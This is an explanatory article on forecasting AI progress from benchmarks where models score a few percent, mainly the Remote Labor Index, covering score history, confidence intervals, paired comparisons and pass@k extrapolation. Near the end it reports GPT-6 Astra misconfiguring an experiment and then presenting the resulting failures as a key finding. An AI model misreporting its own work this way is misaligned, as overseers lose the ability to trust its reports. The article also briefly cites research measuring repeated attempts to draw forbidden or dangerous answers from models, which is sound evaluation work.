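# Forecasting AI progress from benchmarks on which models still succeed at only a few percent of tasks

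## What a score of a few percent tells a forecaster

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether a system has completed each one. A system's success rate is the percentage of tasks it completes, so six out of 240 is 2.5%. Because successive systems are tested on the same tasks, their scores form a record of progress, which forecasters try to extend to predict what AI will be able to do next year. They usually follow the best score to date, which is the highest success rate published for any system up to a given day.

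Forecasting is hardest when the best score is only a few percent. Scores near 0% are at the benchmark's floor, where it hardly separates one system from another. A system that completes two tasks in a hundred may be far better than one that completes none, or it may have been lucky. The ceiling is the highest success rate attainable in practice, often below 100% because some tasks or answers are faulty. When the best systems score so near the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates them, researchers call it saturated and build a harder one.

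That cycle is one reason why new benchmarks so often start near zero. A task that every current model can already do doesn't show which model is better, so designers tend to leave such tasks out. The other reason is all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a job has ten independent parts, a system gets each part right 70% of the time, and one bad part ruins the whole. The system completes 0.7¹⁰ of such jobs, or about 2.8%. If it got each part right 90% of the time, it would complete 35%. Real jobs do not divide so neatly, but a score of 2.8% does not necessarily mean "almost no ability", since the system in this example does most of the work correctly.

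### The Remote Labor Index

Both reasons apply to the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance work from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. The benchmark, described in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025), contains 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, most of them bought from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects fall into 23 categories, including video, architecture, game development, audio and data analysis. Each consists of a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours, and the mean was 28.9 hours because a few took more than 100.

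An AI agent (a model working with tools over many steps) receives the brief and the files and must return finished work. Three human evaluators independently compare its deliverable with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority decides. The success rate, which Mazeika and colleagues call the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the evaluators find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's, with no partial credit for work that falls just short. In the first round, the evaluators found corrupt or unusable files in 17.6% of the deliverables and missing pieces in 35.7%. Such faults can make a project fail even if the rest of the work is good.

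The designers also excluded content writing and related categories because models could already complete many such projects and including them would teach little. They did not remove individual projects that models had solved from the categories they kept. The first scores on the index are therefore success rates on the remaining projects, and a different selection would have produced different starting scores.

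The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, and the research team rechecked every deliverable they had accepted. To look for good work wrongly rejected, two authors re-judged a random sample of 50 projects and found no case. That is reassuring, but a clean sample of 50 only rules out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above 5.8%, which is more than twice the best score at the time. The highest achievable score for work of ordinary professional quality is probably somewhat below 100%, because a second freelancer given the same 240 briefs would probably not match the first on every one.

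### The best scores so far

Mazeika and colleagues published the first results on 28 October 2025. Manus, a commercial AI agent, scored highest at 2.5%, and the five other systems in the main comparison scored between 0.8% and 2.1%. Manus had produced most of its work that June.

In summer 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores for two newer models from the developer Anthropic: 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. It gave the previous record as 4.17%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but did not say when that score first appeared. The Center ran the agents, and its partner Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, ran the human evaluations.

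Some accounts of the same results give Fable 5's score as 16.1%. *AI打工大排行* (2026), a 12 July report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. A rate of 16.1% on 218 projects is 35 successes. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its score would have been 14.6%. The later figure of 15.8% matches 38 successes in the full 240.

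Then the record more than doubled. Anthropic released its next models on 9 November 2026 with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the benchmark table on the product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists Fable 5.2 at 41.3%. Anthropic does not say there who ran the agents or who judged their work, and refers readers to the system card, the model's accompanying technical report. Scale Labs takes requests to evaluate models, so it may well have judged this result too, but that is a guess.

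| Published | System | Success rate | Matching count out of 240 | Who ran the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| Before summer 2026, exact date not stated | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | Scale Labs (judging) |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | Center for AI Safety (agents), Scale Labs (judging) |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | Center for AI Safety (agents), Scale Labs (judging) |
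| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | Published by Anthropic, evaluators not named |

The counts are calculated from the percentages. The 8.3% row does not strictly belong in a series of records, because the Center published that score at the same time as 15.8%. The last row depends on a single model. The next-best model in Anthropic's table, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 21.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%, so without the top model the record in November 2026 would have been about half as high. Because the best score to date is a maximum, a single release can raise it a long way in a day.

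Descriptions of the index go out of date quickly for the same reason. The research group Epoch AI takes its results from the two public leaderboards that the Center and Scale AI maintain, but the summary in its *Remote Labor Index* still puts current scores in the low single digits, which stopped being true in the summer.

### Odds, log odds and doubling time

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing these steps. The step from 2.5% to 4.17% is less than two points and the step from 15.8% to 41.3% is more than twenty-five, but the first started from almost nothing. Forecasters therefore often work with odds, which are successes divided by failures, or p/(1−p) for a success rate p. Manus had 6 successes and 234 failures, so its odds were 6/234, or about 0.026. At low success rates, the odds nearly equal the success rate. At higher rates the odds grow much faster, reaching 1 at 50% and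 9 at 90%, and they have no upper limit.

The log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. For Manus, with a success rate of 2.5%, they are ln(1/39), or −3.66. They are 0 at a success rate of 50% and +3.66 at 97.5%. Each doubling of the odds adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the log odds, whatever the starting point. So if the odds grow by a constant factor every month, the log odds plotted against time form a straight line, which is easy to fit and extend.

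A doubling time, the time in which a quantity doubles, means little unless one knows whether it describes the success rate or the odds. For a quantity that grows from a to b in time t, the doubling time is t × ln 2 / ln(b/a). If a score rises from 2% to 8% in ten months, the success rate doubles twice, so its doubling time is five months. The odds rise from 0.0204 to 0.0870, which gives a doubling time of 4.8 months, almost the same. If the score instead rises from 20% to 80% in ten months, the doubling time of the success rate is still five months, but the odds rise from 0.25 to 4, which is four doublings of two and a half months each. From 80%, only the odds can double again.

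### Two questions about the future

A forecaster can use a record like this one to estimate the best score on a given date, or the date when some system will first reach a given score. For example, a forecaster could ask "What will the best score on the Remote Labor Index be on 1 July 2027?" or "When will the best score reach 60%?"

Predicting the best score on a given date and predicting when a given score will be reached are closely tied, because the best score to date can never fall. The probability that it is 60% or more on 1 July 2027 equals the probability that some system reaches 60% on or before that day. Someone who has worked out the probabilities for every score on every date has therefore answered both questions.

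The score on a given date always lies between 0% and 100%, but models may never reach a given score, because the benchmark's ceiling turns out to be lower or because testers stop running it. A forecast of when models will reach a score therefore has to leave some probability for "never". The effect of a timing error on the forecast score also depends on the success rate. If the odds of success double every three months, a one-month timing error changes the forecast score by about half a point at a success rate of 2.5%, but by nearly six points around 50%.

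Either question must also specify which results count. Someone who asked in October 2025 when the best score would pass 40% could answer 9 November 2026 if the question accepts scores that developers publish for their own models. If it accepts only scores published by the makers of the index, the answer depends on when they list one above 40%.

A correct forecast of a score would not settle what the score means for the economy. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, treated that as a separate question when it covered the summer results, comparing the growth of AI capability with the growth of what humans do comparatively well. The projects that Manus completed on the index were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, so a success rate of 2.5% earned 1.2% of the money. The index also excludes work that requires talking to the client or belonging to a team, and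 Mazeika and colleagues warn that an AI scoring 100% could still do worse than humans at the kinds of work left out. There is also direct evidence that a model with a much higher score can still fall short of what an employer needs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2, the model that scored 41.3%.

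### Where the errors come in

Even a forecast that is only about the score can go wrong at several points between the first number and the final interval:

1. The count is small. With a slightly different set of 240 projects, the six successes of October 2025 could easily have been four or nine.
2. The pass mark hides progress. An agent can go from hopeless to nearly acceptable on a hundred projects without any change in its success rate.
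3. The test changes between dates. By summer 2026 the Center for AI Safety was running models in stronger scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and time) and with larger budgets, so part of the rise may not come from the models.
4. Several curves fit a few low scores equally well, and they disagree about what follows.
5. The growth rate is uncertain even when the curve is right. Two or three early scores hardly determine it, and a rate borrowed from older benchmarks or from general measures of AI capability may not carry over.
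6. The forecaster may be too sure. An interval can come out too narrow even after an allowance for everything above, and the best check on that is how often earlier forecasts of the same kind contained the score that later came in.

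## How uncertain a single low score is

A benchmark has a limited number of tasks, so luck affects the score. Suppose an agent's true success rate (the share it would complete over a very large number of tasks of the same kind) is 2.5%, and the 240 projects are independent draws from those tasks. The agent will then complete exactly six projects, a score of 2.5%, only 16% of the time. It will complete three or fewer 15% of the time, and 8% of the time it will complete ten or more, enough to match or beat the 4.17% record that Claude Opus 4.6 later held.

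### From a percentage to a count

The uncertainty depends on the number of successes, so a forecaster has to work out that number from the published percentage. The leaderboard on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page gives scores to two decimal places, with a note that they have no confidence interval. Its low scores of 2.50%, 2.92%, 3.75% and 4.17% correspond to 6, 7, 9 and 10 successes out of 240.

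Converting the percentages to counts is also a way to check the denominator. According to the same page, all leaderboard scores come from a private set of 230 projects, but 6 successes out of 230 would be 2.61%, not 2.5%, so the published percentages must refer to all 240. The 16.1% for Claude Fable 5 in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* doesn't correspond to a whole number of successes out of 240 because it comes from a partial evaluation of 218 projects.

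### The normal and Wilson intervals

A 95% confidence interval is a range for the true success rate, computed by a method whose ranges contain the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. It applies only to the agent that took the test, not to later agents.

The textbook method treats the score as normally distributed. For a success rate p on n tasks:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.025 × 0.975/240) = 0.0101

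About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its mean, so the interval is 0.025 ± 1.96 × 0.0101, or about 0.5% to 4.5%.

This method works poorly near the floor because it computes the standard error from the observed rate, and at low rates the standard error changes quickly with the rate. The interval excludes 5%, but if the true rate were 5%, the standard error would be 1.4 points and a score of 2.5% would be 1.8 standard errors too low, which is not very unusual. The interval includes 1%, even though a score of 2.5% would be unusual if that were the true rate, since the standard error would be only 0.64 points and the score would be 2.3 standard errors too high.

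The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, corrects this by computing the standard error separately for each candidate rate. It keeps a candidate only if the observed score lies within 1.96 of that candidate's own standard errors. The limits are the solutions of a quadratic equation. With x successes in n tasks and z = 1.96, they are:

(x + z²/2 ± z√(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

For 6 successes in 240:

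(6 + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(5.85 + 0.96)) / 243.84 = (7.92 ± 5.11) / 243.84

The interval therefore runs from about 1.2% to 5.3%. It extends 2.8 points above the score and only 1.3 points below it.

### Clopper–Pearson and Beta–Bernoulli

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses binomial probabilities directly instead of the normal approximation. For 6 successes in 240, the lower limit is 0.9%, the true rate at which an agent would get six or more successes 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is 5.4%, the rate at which it would get six or fewer 2.5% of the time. The interval captures the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but it is wider as a result.

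The Beta–Bernoulli method is Bayesian. It first assumes that every true rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely, then updates on the results. The updated distribution is a Beta distribution whose parameters are the successes plus one and the failures plus one, here Beta(7, 235). Its middle 95% runs from 1.2% to 5.3%, the same as the Wilson interval to one decimal place. This range is called a credible interval because, given the starting assumption, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside it. A confidence interval does not guarantee this. A forecaster can also draw random values from the distribution and use them in later calculations.

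A uniform prior treats a success rate of 80% as just as likely as one of 2%, which was an odd starting assumption in October 2025, when the best of the six agents had scored 2.5%. The prior has little effect with 240 tasks, since the average of the updated distribution is 2.9%, close to the observed score, but it has more effect with 15 tasks.

### One success in fifteen, or none

Some real tests have only 15 tasks, such as the 2025 AIME II, a mathematics competition. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports intervals for models' scores on it. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the normal approximation for large samples. On these 15 questions, some of the normal intervals extended below 0% or above 100%, and others shrank to a single point.

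With one success in 15, the observed rate is 6.7%, but the true rate could be 2% or 25%. The Wilson interval runs from 1.2% to 29.8%, the Clopper–Pearson interval from 0.2% to 31.9%, and the Beta–Bernoulli interval from 1.6% to 30.2%. The normal interval runs from −6% to 19%, even though a success rate can't be negative.

With no successes at all, the normal method gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the agent could never succeed. A better limit follows from the chance of failing every task, which is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3, the result is close to 3/n when n is large. So zero successes in 240 tasks puts the true rate below about 1.25%, with 95% confidence. For 15 tasks the shortcut gives 20% and the exact formula 18%. (This is a one-sided limit. The upper end of a two-sided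 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is about 3.7/n.)

A zero on a small test is weak evidence. An agent with a true success rate of 2.5% would fail every task on a 15-task test 68% of the time, and it takes 119 failures in a row to rule out 2.5% at the 95% level. Dropping zeros from a series because their logarithm is undefined keeps only the luckier early systems, which makes later growth look slower than it was.

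### Which interval to use

Two sets of simulations compare these methods. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 tasks. They then measured each method's coverage, the share of its intervals that contained the true rate. At 100 tasks, the coverage of the normal method's 95% intervals was only 92.5%. The Wilson and Beta–Bernoulli intervals came close to 95% even on small tests, and the paper recommends either method.

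That average understates the problem for models that score near zero, because only about one in twenty of their simulated models had a true rate below 5%. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used a harder set of twelve rates from 2% to 98%, four of them within five points of 0% or 100%. He ran 2,000 simulated tests for each combination of rate and test size, with up to 100 tasks per test, to choose the default methods for his software package evalstats.

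| Method | Average coverage | Coverage with 15 tasks | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82.6% | 69.1% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 95.6% | 90.8% |
| Beta–Bernoulli | 94.9% | 96.7% | 81.0% |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 96.3% | 89.0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 98.6% | 95.0% |

The Jeffreys interval is another Bayesian method, with a starting assumption that favors rates near 0% and 100%. It did slightly better than Wilson on a measure that combines coverage and width, but Arawjo recommends Wilson for a single score because he prefers to keep the package's methods non-Bayesian where he can. Clopper–Pearson intervals were about 10% wider than Wilson intervals on average. Arawjo also warns against the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results to estimate their spread. Its basic version covered the true rate only 82.5% of the time, and if a model fails every task, every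 resample will also contain only failures.

Neither simulation went up to 240 tasks, but the binomial formula gives the coverage at that size. At a true rate of 2.5%, the normal interval contains the true rate 93.2% of the time and the Wilson interval 94.3%, so the gap has mostly closed. The normal method's errors are still lopsided, with the whole interval falling below the true rate 6.0% of the time and above it only 0.8% of the time. A forecaster who uses it will too often put the starting point too low and so overestimate the growth since then. The Wilson interval takes no more effort to compute, so there is little reason to use anything simpler.

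### Why a small count matters so much for growth

An error of one or two points sounds minor. Growth, however, depends on ratios, and two points is most of a score of 2.5%. The Wilson intervals for the scores reported so far show the difference:

| Successes out of 240 | Success rate | 95% Wilson interval | Width in points | Upper limit divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.5% | 1.2% to 5.3% | 4.2 | 4.6 |
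| 10 | 4.2% | 2.3% to 7.5% | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 8.3% | 5.5% to 12.5% | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| 38 | 15.8% | 11.8% to 21.0% | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| 99 | 41.3% | 35.2% to 47.6% | 12.4 | 1.4 |

In percentage points the lowest score is the most precise of the five. In relative terms it is by far the least precise.

There is a quick formula for the relative error. A small change in ln p equals the change in p divided by p, so the standard error of ln p is the ordinary standard error divided by p. That works out to √((1 − p)/successes), or roughly 1/√successes when p is small. For six successes it is 1/√6, or 0.41. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.80, and e^0.80 is 2.2, so the true rate could plausibly be 2.2 times higher or lower than the score. (For log odds, the standard error is √(1/successes + 1/failures), which is also 0.41 here.)

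In the formula, the uncertainty depends almost entirely on the number of successes, so adding tasks helps mainly by producing more successes. Cutting the uncertainty factor from 2.2 to 1.5 would take 24 successes, which means 960 projects at a 2.5% success rate.

### Does 10 out of 240 beat 6 out of 240?

The record rose from 6 successes to 10, an increase of two thirds. If the counts are independent, the standard error of the log ratio is √(1/6 + 1/10), or 0.52, so the observed log ratio of ln(10/6) = 0.51 is about one standard error above zero. The 95% interval for the ratio of the true rates runs from 0.6 to 4.6, which is consistent with anything from a 40% decline to more than a quadrupling. Sampling from the two Beta distributions gives about an 84% probability that the newer agent's true rate is higher. The two scores are therefore decent evidence of some improvement but almost useless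 for estimating a growth rate.

Later scores can show that the success rate grew, but the size of the growth remains uncertain. The rate rose by a factor of 16.5, from 6 successes to 99, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 37 for that factor. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the small number of early successes, so testing Fable 5.2 on ten times as many projects would barely narrow the interval. Narrowing it much would require giving the 2025 agents a larger test from the same period with the same judges, which is no longer possible.

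The first score was also the best of six, and the best of several noisy scores tends to overstate the true success rate. The six agents in the main comparison by Mazeika and colleagues had 6, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 2 successes, an average of 4.2. If all six had shared the same true rate and their results were independent, the best of them would have had about 7 successes on average. The first round is therefore weak evidence that Manus was better than the others. Even the Wilson interval for the last-placed agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, extends to 3.0%, which is above Manus's score.

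### Comparing the same tasks pair by pair

The calculation with independent counts is right when two agents face different tasks, or when a forecaster has only their percentages. But Manus and Opus 4.6 faced the same projects, and some projects are easier than others for every agent. A paired comparison accounts for this by using only the projects on which one agent succeeds and the other fails.

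Suppose Opus 4.6 completed the six projects that Manus completed, plus four more. McNemar's test uses only the four projects on which the agents differ. If the agents were equally good, each of those would be a coin toss, and one agent would win all four 12.5% of the time. Arawjo recommends a version called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and here gives 6.3%. If the two agents instead completed entirely different projects, they would differ on 16, ten completed by Opus 4.6 and six by Manus, and the mid-p value would be 33%.

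The overlap therefore makes a large difference, although even in the best case, complete overlap, the p-value is above the usual 5% threshold. One more success for Opus 4.6, still with complete overlap, would have lowered it to 3.1%.

Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval for the size of the difference. It adds one to each of the two counts of differing projects and two to the total number of projects, then applies the normal approximation. If the projects solved by the two models overlap completely, the interval for the improvement runs from −0.3 to +3.6 percentage points. If they don't overlap at all, it runs from −1.8 to +5.1. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method for paired results. In Arawjo's simulations, that method had worst-case coverage of 89.0%, against 91.7% for Bonett–Price, and it deteriorated beyond about 125 tasks. This favors Bonett–Price for an index of 240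 projects.

An outsider cannot run either calculation from the leaderboard, which lists only each agent's total. Publishing the passes and failures by project would take the testers very little work and could cut the standard error of the log ratio from 0.52 to 0.26 if the overlap is complete.

### These tasks or new tasks of the same kind

All the single-score intervals above treat the 240 projects as a random sample from a larger population of projects. Whether that is appropriate depends on what the forecaster wants to know. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, distinguishes two quantities one might estimate. The first is the average success probability on the problems in the benchmark, which suits a comparison of two models on the same published test. The second is the average over a population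 of problems that the benchmark represents.

The difference matters because an agent may succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next. If Manus always completes the same six projects and never completes any other, every repeat of the test would give 2.5%, so its rate on these 240 projects is certain. Its rate on 240 new projects is still uncertain, because they might include three it can do, or eleven. If Manus instead has a 2.5% chance on every project, its score would vary as much on a repeat of the same projects as on new ones. Both cases can produce a score of six, so a single run is not enough to distinguish them.

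The variance of a single result, p(1 − p), is the sum of the variation between tasks and the variation between runs on the same task. Uncertainty about a model's score on new tasks includes both parts, while uncertainty about its score on the fixed tasks includes only the variation between runs. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the two parts by running 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems, under two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. For the median model, differences between problems accounted for 74% of the variance.

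A common shortcut is to treat 99 problems with five runs each as 495 independent results. Zhou and colleagues found that the resulting interval was about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the 99 problems themselves. With intervals suited to new problems, they could not distinguish between the two models in 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs on their leaderboard. Repeating runs adds no problems, so even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the intervals for new problems by only 14% for the median model.

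If the same split held for the Remote Labor Index, the standard error of Manus's score on these exact projects would be about 0.5 points instead of 1.0. But short programming problems are a poor guide to freelance projects that take many hours, and agents scoring near zero may succeed only some of the time on the few projects they can complete. The 0.5 figure is therefore an illustration of how much smaller the standard error could be, not an estimate of it.

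Future agents will face the same 240 projects, so for forecasting the index itself, an ordinary Wilson interval probably overstates the noise in each score. That wider interval is the right one for a claim about freelance work in general. It is also right for applying the index's early growth rate to another benchmark, because the growth from 2.5% depends partly on how many easy projects the designers happened to collect.

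For those broader claims, even the Wilson interval may be too narrow, because it assumes that the projects are independent draws. Mazeika and colleagues hired 358 freelancers, collected 550 samples of their past work and filtered these down to the final set, so some projects may share an author. The early successes also clustered by type of work, especially in audio and image projects. To account for this kind of clustering, *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) widens the ordinary interval by a factor of √(1 + (V − 1)ρ), where V is the number of tasks per source and ρ is the correlation between results from the same source. With ten projects per category, roughly the average in the index, a correlation of only 0.1 would widen the interval by 38%.

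The correction depends on a good estimate of ρ, and six successes are too few to provide one. In one of the paper's tests, which counted a task as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, the widened 95% intervals covered the true score only 76% of the time when there were ten sources of ten tasks each.

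## Finding progress when almost every attempt fails

Manus succeeded on six tasks and failed on 234, and all the failures count the same in its score. A forecaster who can see whether the failed attempts are getting better has much more evidence than the six successes provide.

### How a pass-or-fail score hides improvement

If a task has 20 independent steps that must all succeed, an agent that gets each step right with probability r completes the task with probability r²⁰.

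| Reliability per step | Success rate on the whole task | Expected successes on 240 such tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 0.0002 |
| 70% | 0.08% | 0.2 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 3 |
| 90% | 12% | 29 |
| 95% | 36% | 86 |
| 97.5% | 60% | 145 |

An agent whose success rate per step rises from 50% to 70% has become much better at the work, but it would most likely score zero on a benchmark of 240 such tasks both before and after. A rise from 80% to 95% per step multiplies the score by 31.

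The negative logarithm of the success rate, −ln p, removes most of this distortion. In the last four rows it is 4.5, 2.1, 1.0 and 0.5, so it roughly halves each time the errors per step halve. The same is true for any number of steps, as long as errors are fairly rare. On the Remote Labor Index, −ln p fell from 3.69 at a score of 2.5% to 0.88 at 41.3%. If the projects were chains of 20 equally reliable steps, the best agent's error rate per step would have fallen from about 17% to 4%. It would have halved about twice in a year, a much smaller change than the 16.5-fold rise in the score.

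Real steps are rarely independent, though. An agent that misreads the brief will get many steps wrong at once. Suppose average reliability is still 80% per step, but it is 95% on half of the tasks and 65% on the other half. The agent then completes 18% of the tasks, not 1.2%. An 80% average could in principle produce any success rate from 0% (every attempt goes wrong at exactly four steps) to 80% (every attempt is entirely right or entirely wrong). Agents can also repair mistakes. An agent that fixes half of its errors raises its reliability from 80% to 90% per step and completes 12% of the tasks.

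Steps also differ in difficulty. An agent that always completes nineteen steps of a task but completes the twentieth only 1.2% of the time scores 1.2%, about the same as an agent that completes each of the twenty steps 80% of the time. The first agent's score will stay low until it improves at the one hard step, while the second agent's score will rise with any general improvement. A forecaster needs another measurement to tell the two apart.

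### Repeated attempts

Running an agent many times on each task can reveal small success probabilities that a single run usually misses. The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its tasks and depends heavily on how much the tasks differ. The three agents below all have an expected score of 2.5% with one attempt per project.

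| Success probability per attempt | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% on every project | 2.5% | 22% | 92% |
| Varies widely, mostly near zero | 2.5% | 13% | 29% |
| 100% on six projects, 0% on the other 234 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The middle row uses a Beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 3.9. About 60% of its projects have a success probability below 1 in 1,000, and 8% have a probability above 1 in 10. The numbers are invented, but success probabilities should vary widely, since some tasks have more steps than others or need a skill the agent mostly lacks.

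To estimate pass@k for a task from b runs with s successes, researchers use 1 − C(b − s, k)/C(b, k), where C(b, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of b. This is the share of those choices that include at least one success. One success in ten runs gives an estimated pass@5 of 50%. Putting the observed success rate of 10% into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives 41%, and estimates made this way are too low on average. The estimator works only if k is no larger than b, so forecasters have to extrapolate for larger k.

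### Extrapolating from rare successes

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, an early method for measuring very small success rates. It samples answers to each question until one or two are correct, up to a limit of about 100,000, and divides the successes by the attempts. Small language models that would score zero on an ordinary test had success rates of around 1 in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with model size.

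The team then used its smaller models, with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. In their scaling law, −ln p falls as a power of model size. They derived it by treating each token (word fragment) of the answer as a step that the model must get right, much like the 20-step task. On a programming test, they predicted a score of 5.987% and the model got 5.990%, the result quoted in the abstract. The other three predictions, made with the same method, were 3%, 2% and 19% too high. These predictions are still very good for scores as low as 0.3%, but all the models in a series shared one design and one mix of training data, whereas successive agents on the Remote Labor Index have much less in common.

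Later work studied how success grows with more attempts by the same model. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over a benchmark, progress is much slower, and −ln(pass@k) often falls only as a power of k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues explained why in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). A few tasks have success probabilities so close to zero that they stay unsolved through very many attempts, and these come to dominate the average. The researchers proved that −ln(pass@k) falls as k⁻ᵇ if the density of tasks with success probability p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ near zero. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. They examined models solving 128 mathematics problems and attempts to get forbidden answers out of models with 159 prompts, and most of the distributions had this shape.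 The exception was a small Llama model that gave forbidden answers to every prompt within the allowed attempts, and its −ln(pass@k) fell faster than a power law.

This suggests fitting a distribution to the tasks' success probabilities and computing pass@k from it. On synthetic data, this method estimated the exponent b with about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the pass@k curve. Several of the same researchers improved it in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025). They found that the first version was biased because it sorted success rates into bins of unequal width. They instead fitted a Beta distribution directly to the counts of successes and failures, and gave most of the attempts to the hardest problems. With 10,000 attempts in total, their predictions came much closer than those of earlier methods to results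 based on 10,000 attempts per problem.

The reliability of such predictions depends on the assumed distribution. Ye shows that when k is much larger than the number of runs, the data alone support only a lower bound on pass@k. A task with no successes may have a small success probability or none at all, and ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a success probability as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Ye attributes the narrow ranges of the two fitted methods to their model of task difficulty, which seems right. A forecaster with only a few runs per project should therefore try several distributions before quoting a figure for pass@100.

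Work on rare harmful behavior suggests how large the errors might be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each of 900 queries was to draw dangerous chemical or biological information from a model. They used these estimates to predict the highest probability among 90,000 queries, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method fits a straight line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale, so it is sensitive to which queries are sampled. An error of a factor of ten may be acceptable when deciding whether a danger needs attention, but for a benchmark score of 2.5% it would mean a range from 0.25% to 25%.

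Repeated attempts can mislead in other ways. Kazdan and colleagues assume that each attempt is independent of the others, which excludes agents that learn from feedback on earlier tries. More attempts also produce more lucky passes. Hu and colleagues removed film titles that were common words from one test because models could guess them by chance. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of bad work, there is a 63% chance that it accepts at least one of 100 bad attempts. A high pass@100 is also of little use to a client who would have to find the one good deliverable among a hundred.

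On the Remote Labor Index, the main obstacle is cost. Ten attempts at every project would produce 2,400 deliverables, and three people would have to judge each one.

### Partial credit

Graders can instead give credit for the parts of a task that an agent gets right. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI tried this on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models each received 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task with no human help.

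In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Yet Epoch AI would have rejected the models' work on every task, or sent it back for revision, if an employee had submitted it. Hong later tested newer models and got the same outcome. A pass-or-fail score would have been zero for every model, while the rubric separated the leaders from the rest and showed where they failed.

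The 65% does not mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job because, as Hong and colleagues point out, the items already met may be the easy ones. For instance, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget (the limit on how much text a model may produce) so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under test. A rubric might count this error as one missed item among many, even though it makes the whole report unusable.

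Models with the same average score can also have very different pass rates as they improve. Suppose a rubric has 20 items, and a model must meet all of them to pass a task. A model that always meets 13 items and never the other seven scores 65%, and so does a model that meets each item 65% of the time. If the second model reaches 95% per item, it will pass 36% of the tasks, assuming independence. The first could also reach an average of 95% by mastering six of its seven missing items, but it would still pass no tasks. Forecasters therefore need results for each item, especially the items that models miss most often.

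Dropping even one solved task from a small benchmark can also hide the start of the rise that forecasters are looking for. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and the organization has partly automated that step. Counting the task as a success would have raised the leading model's pass rate from zero to 8% or 9%.

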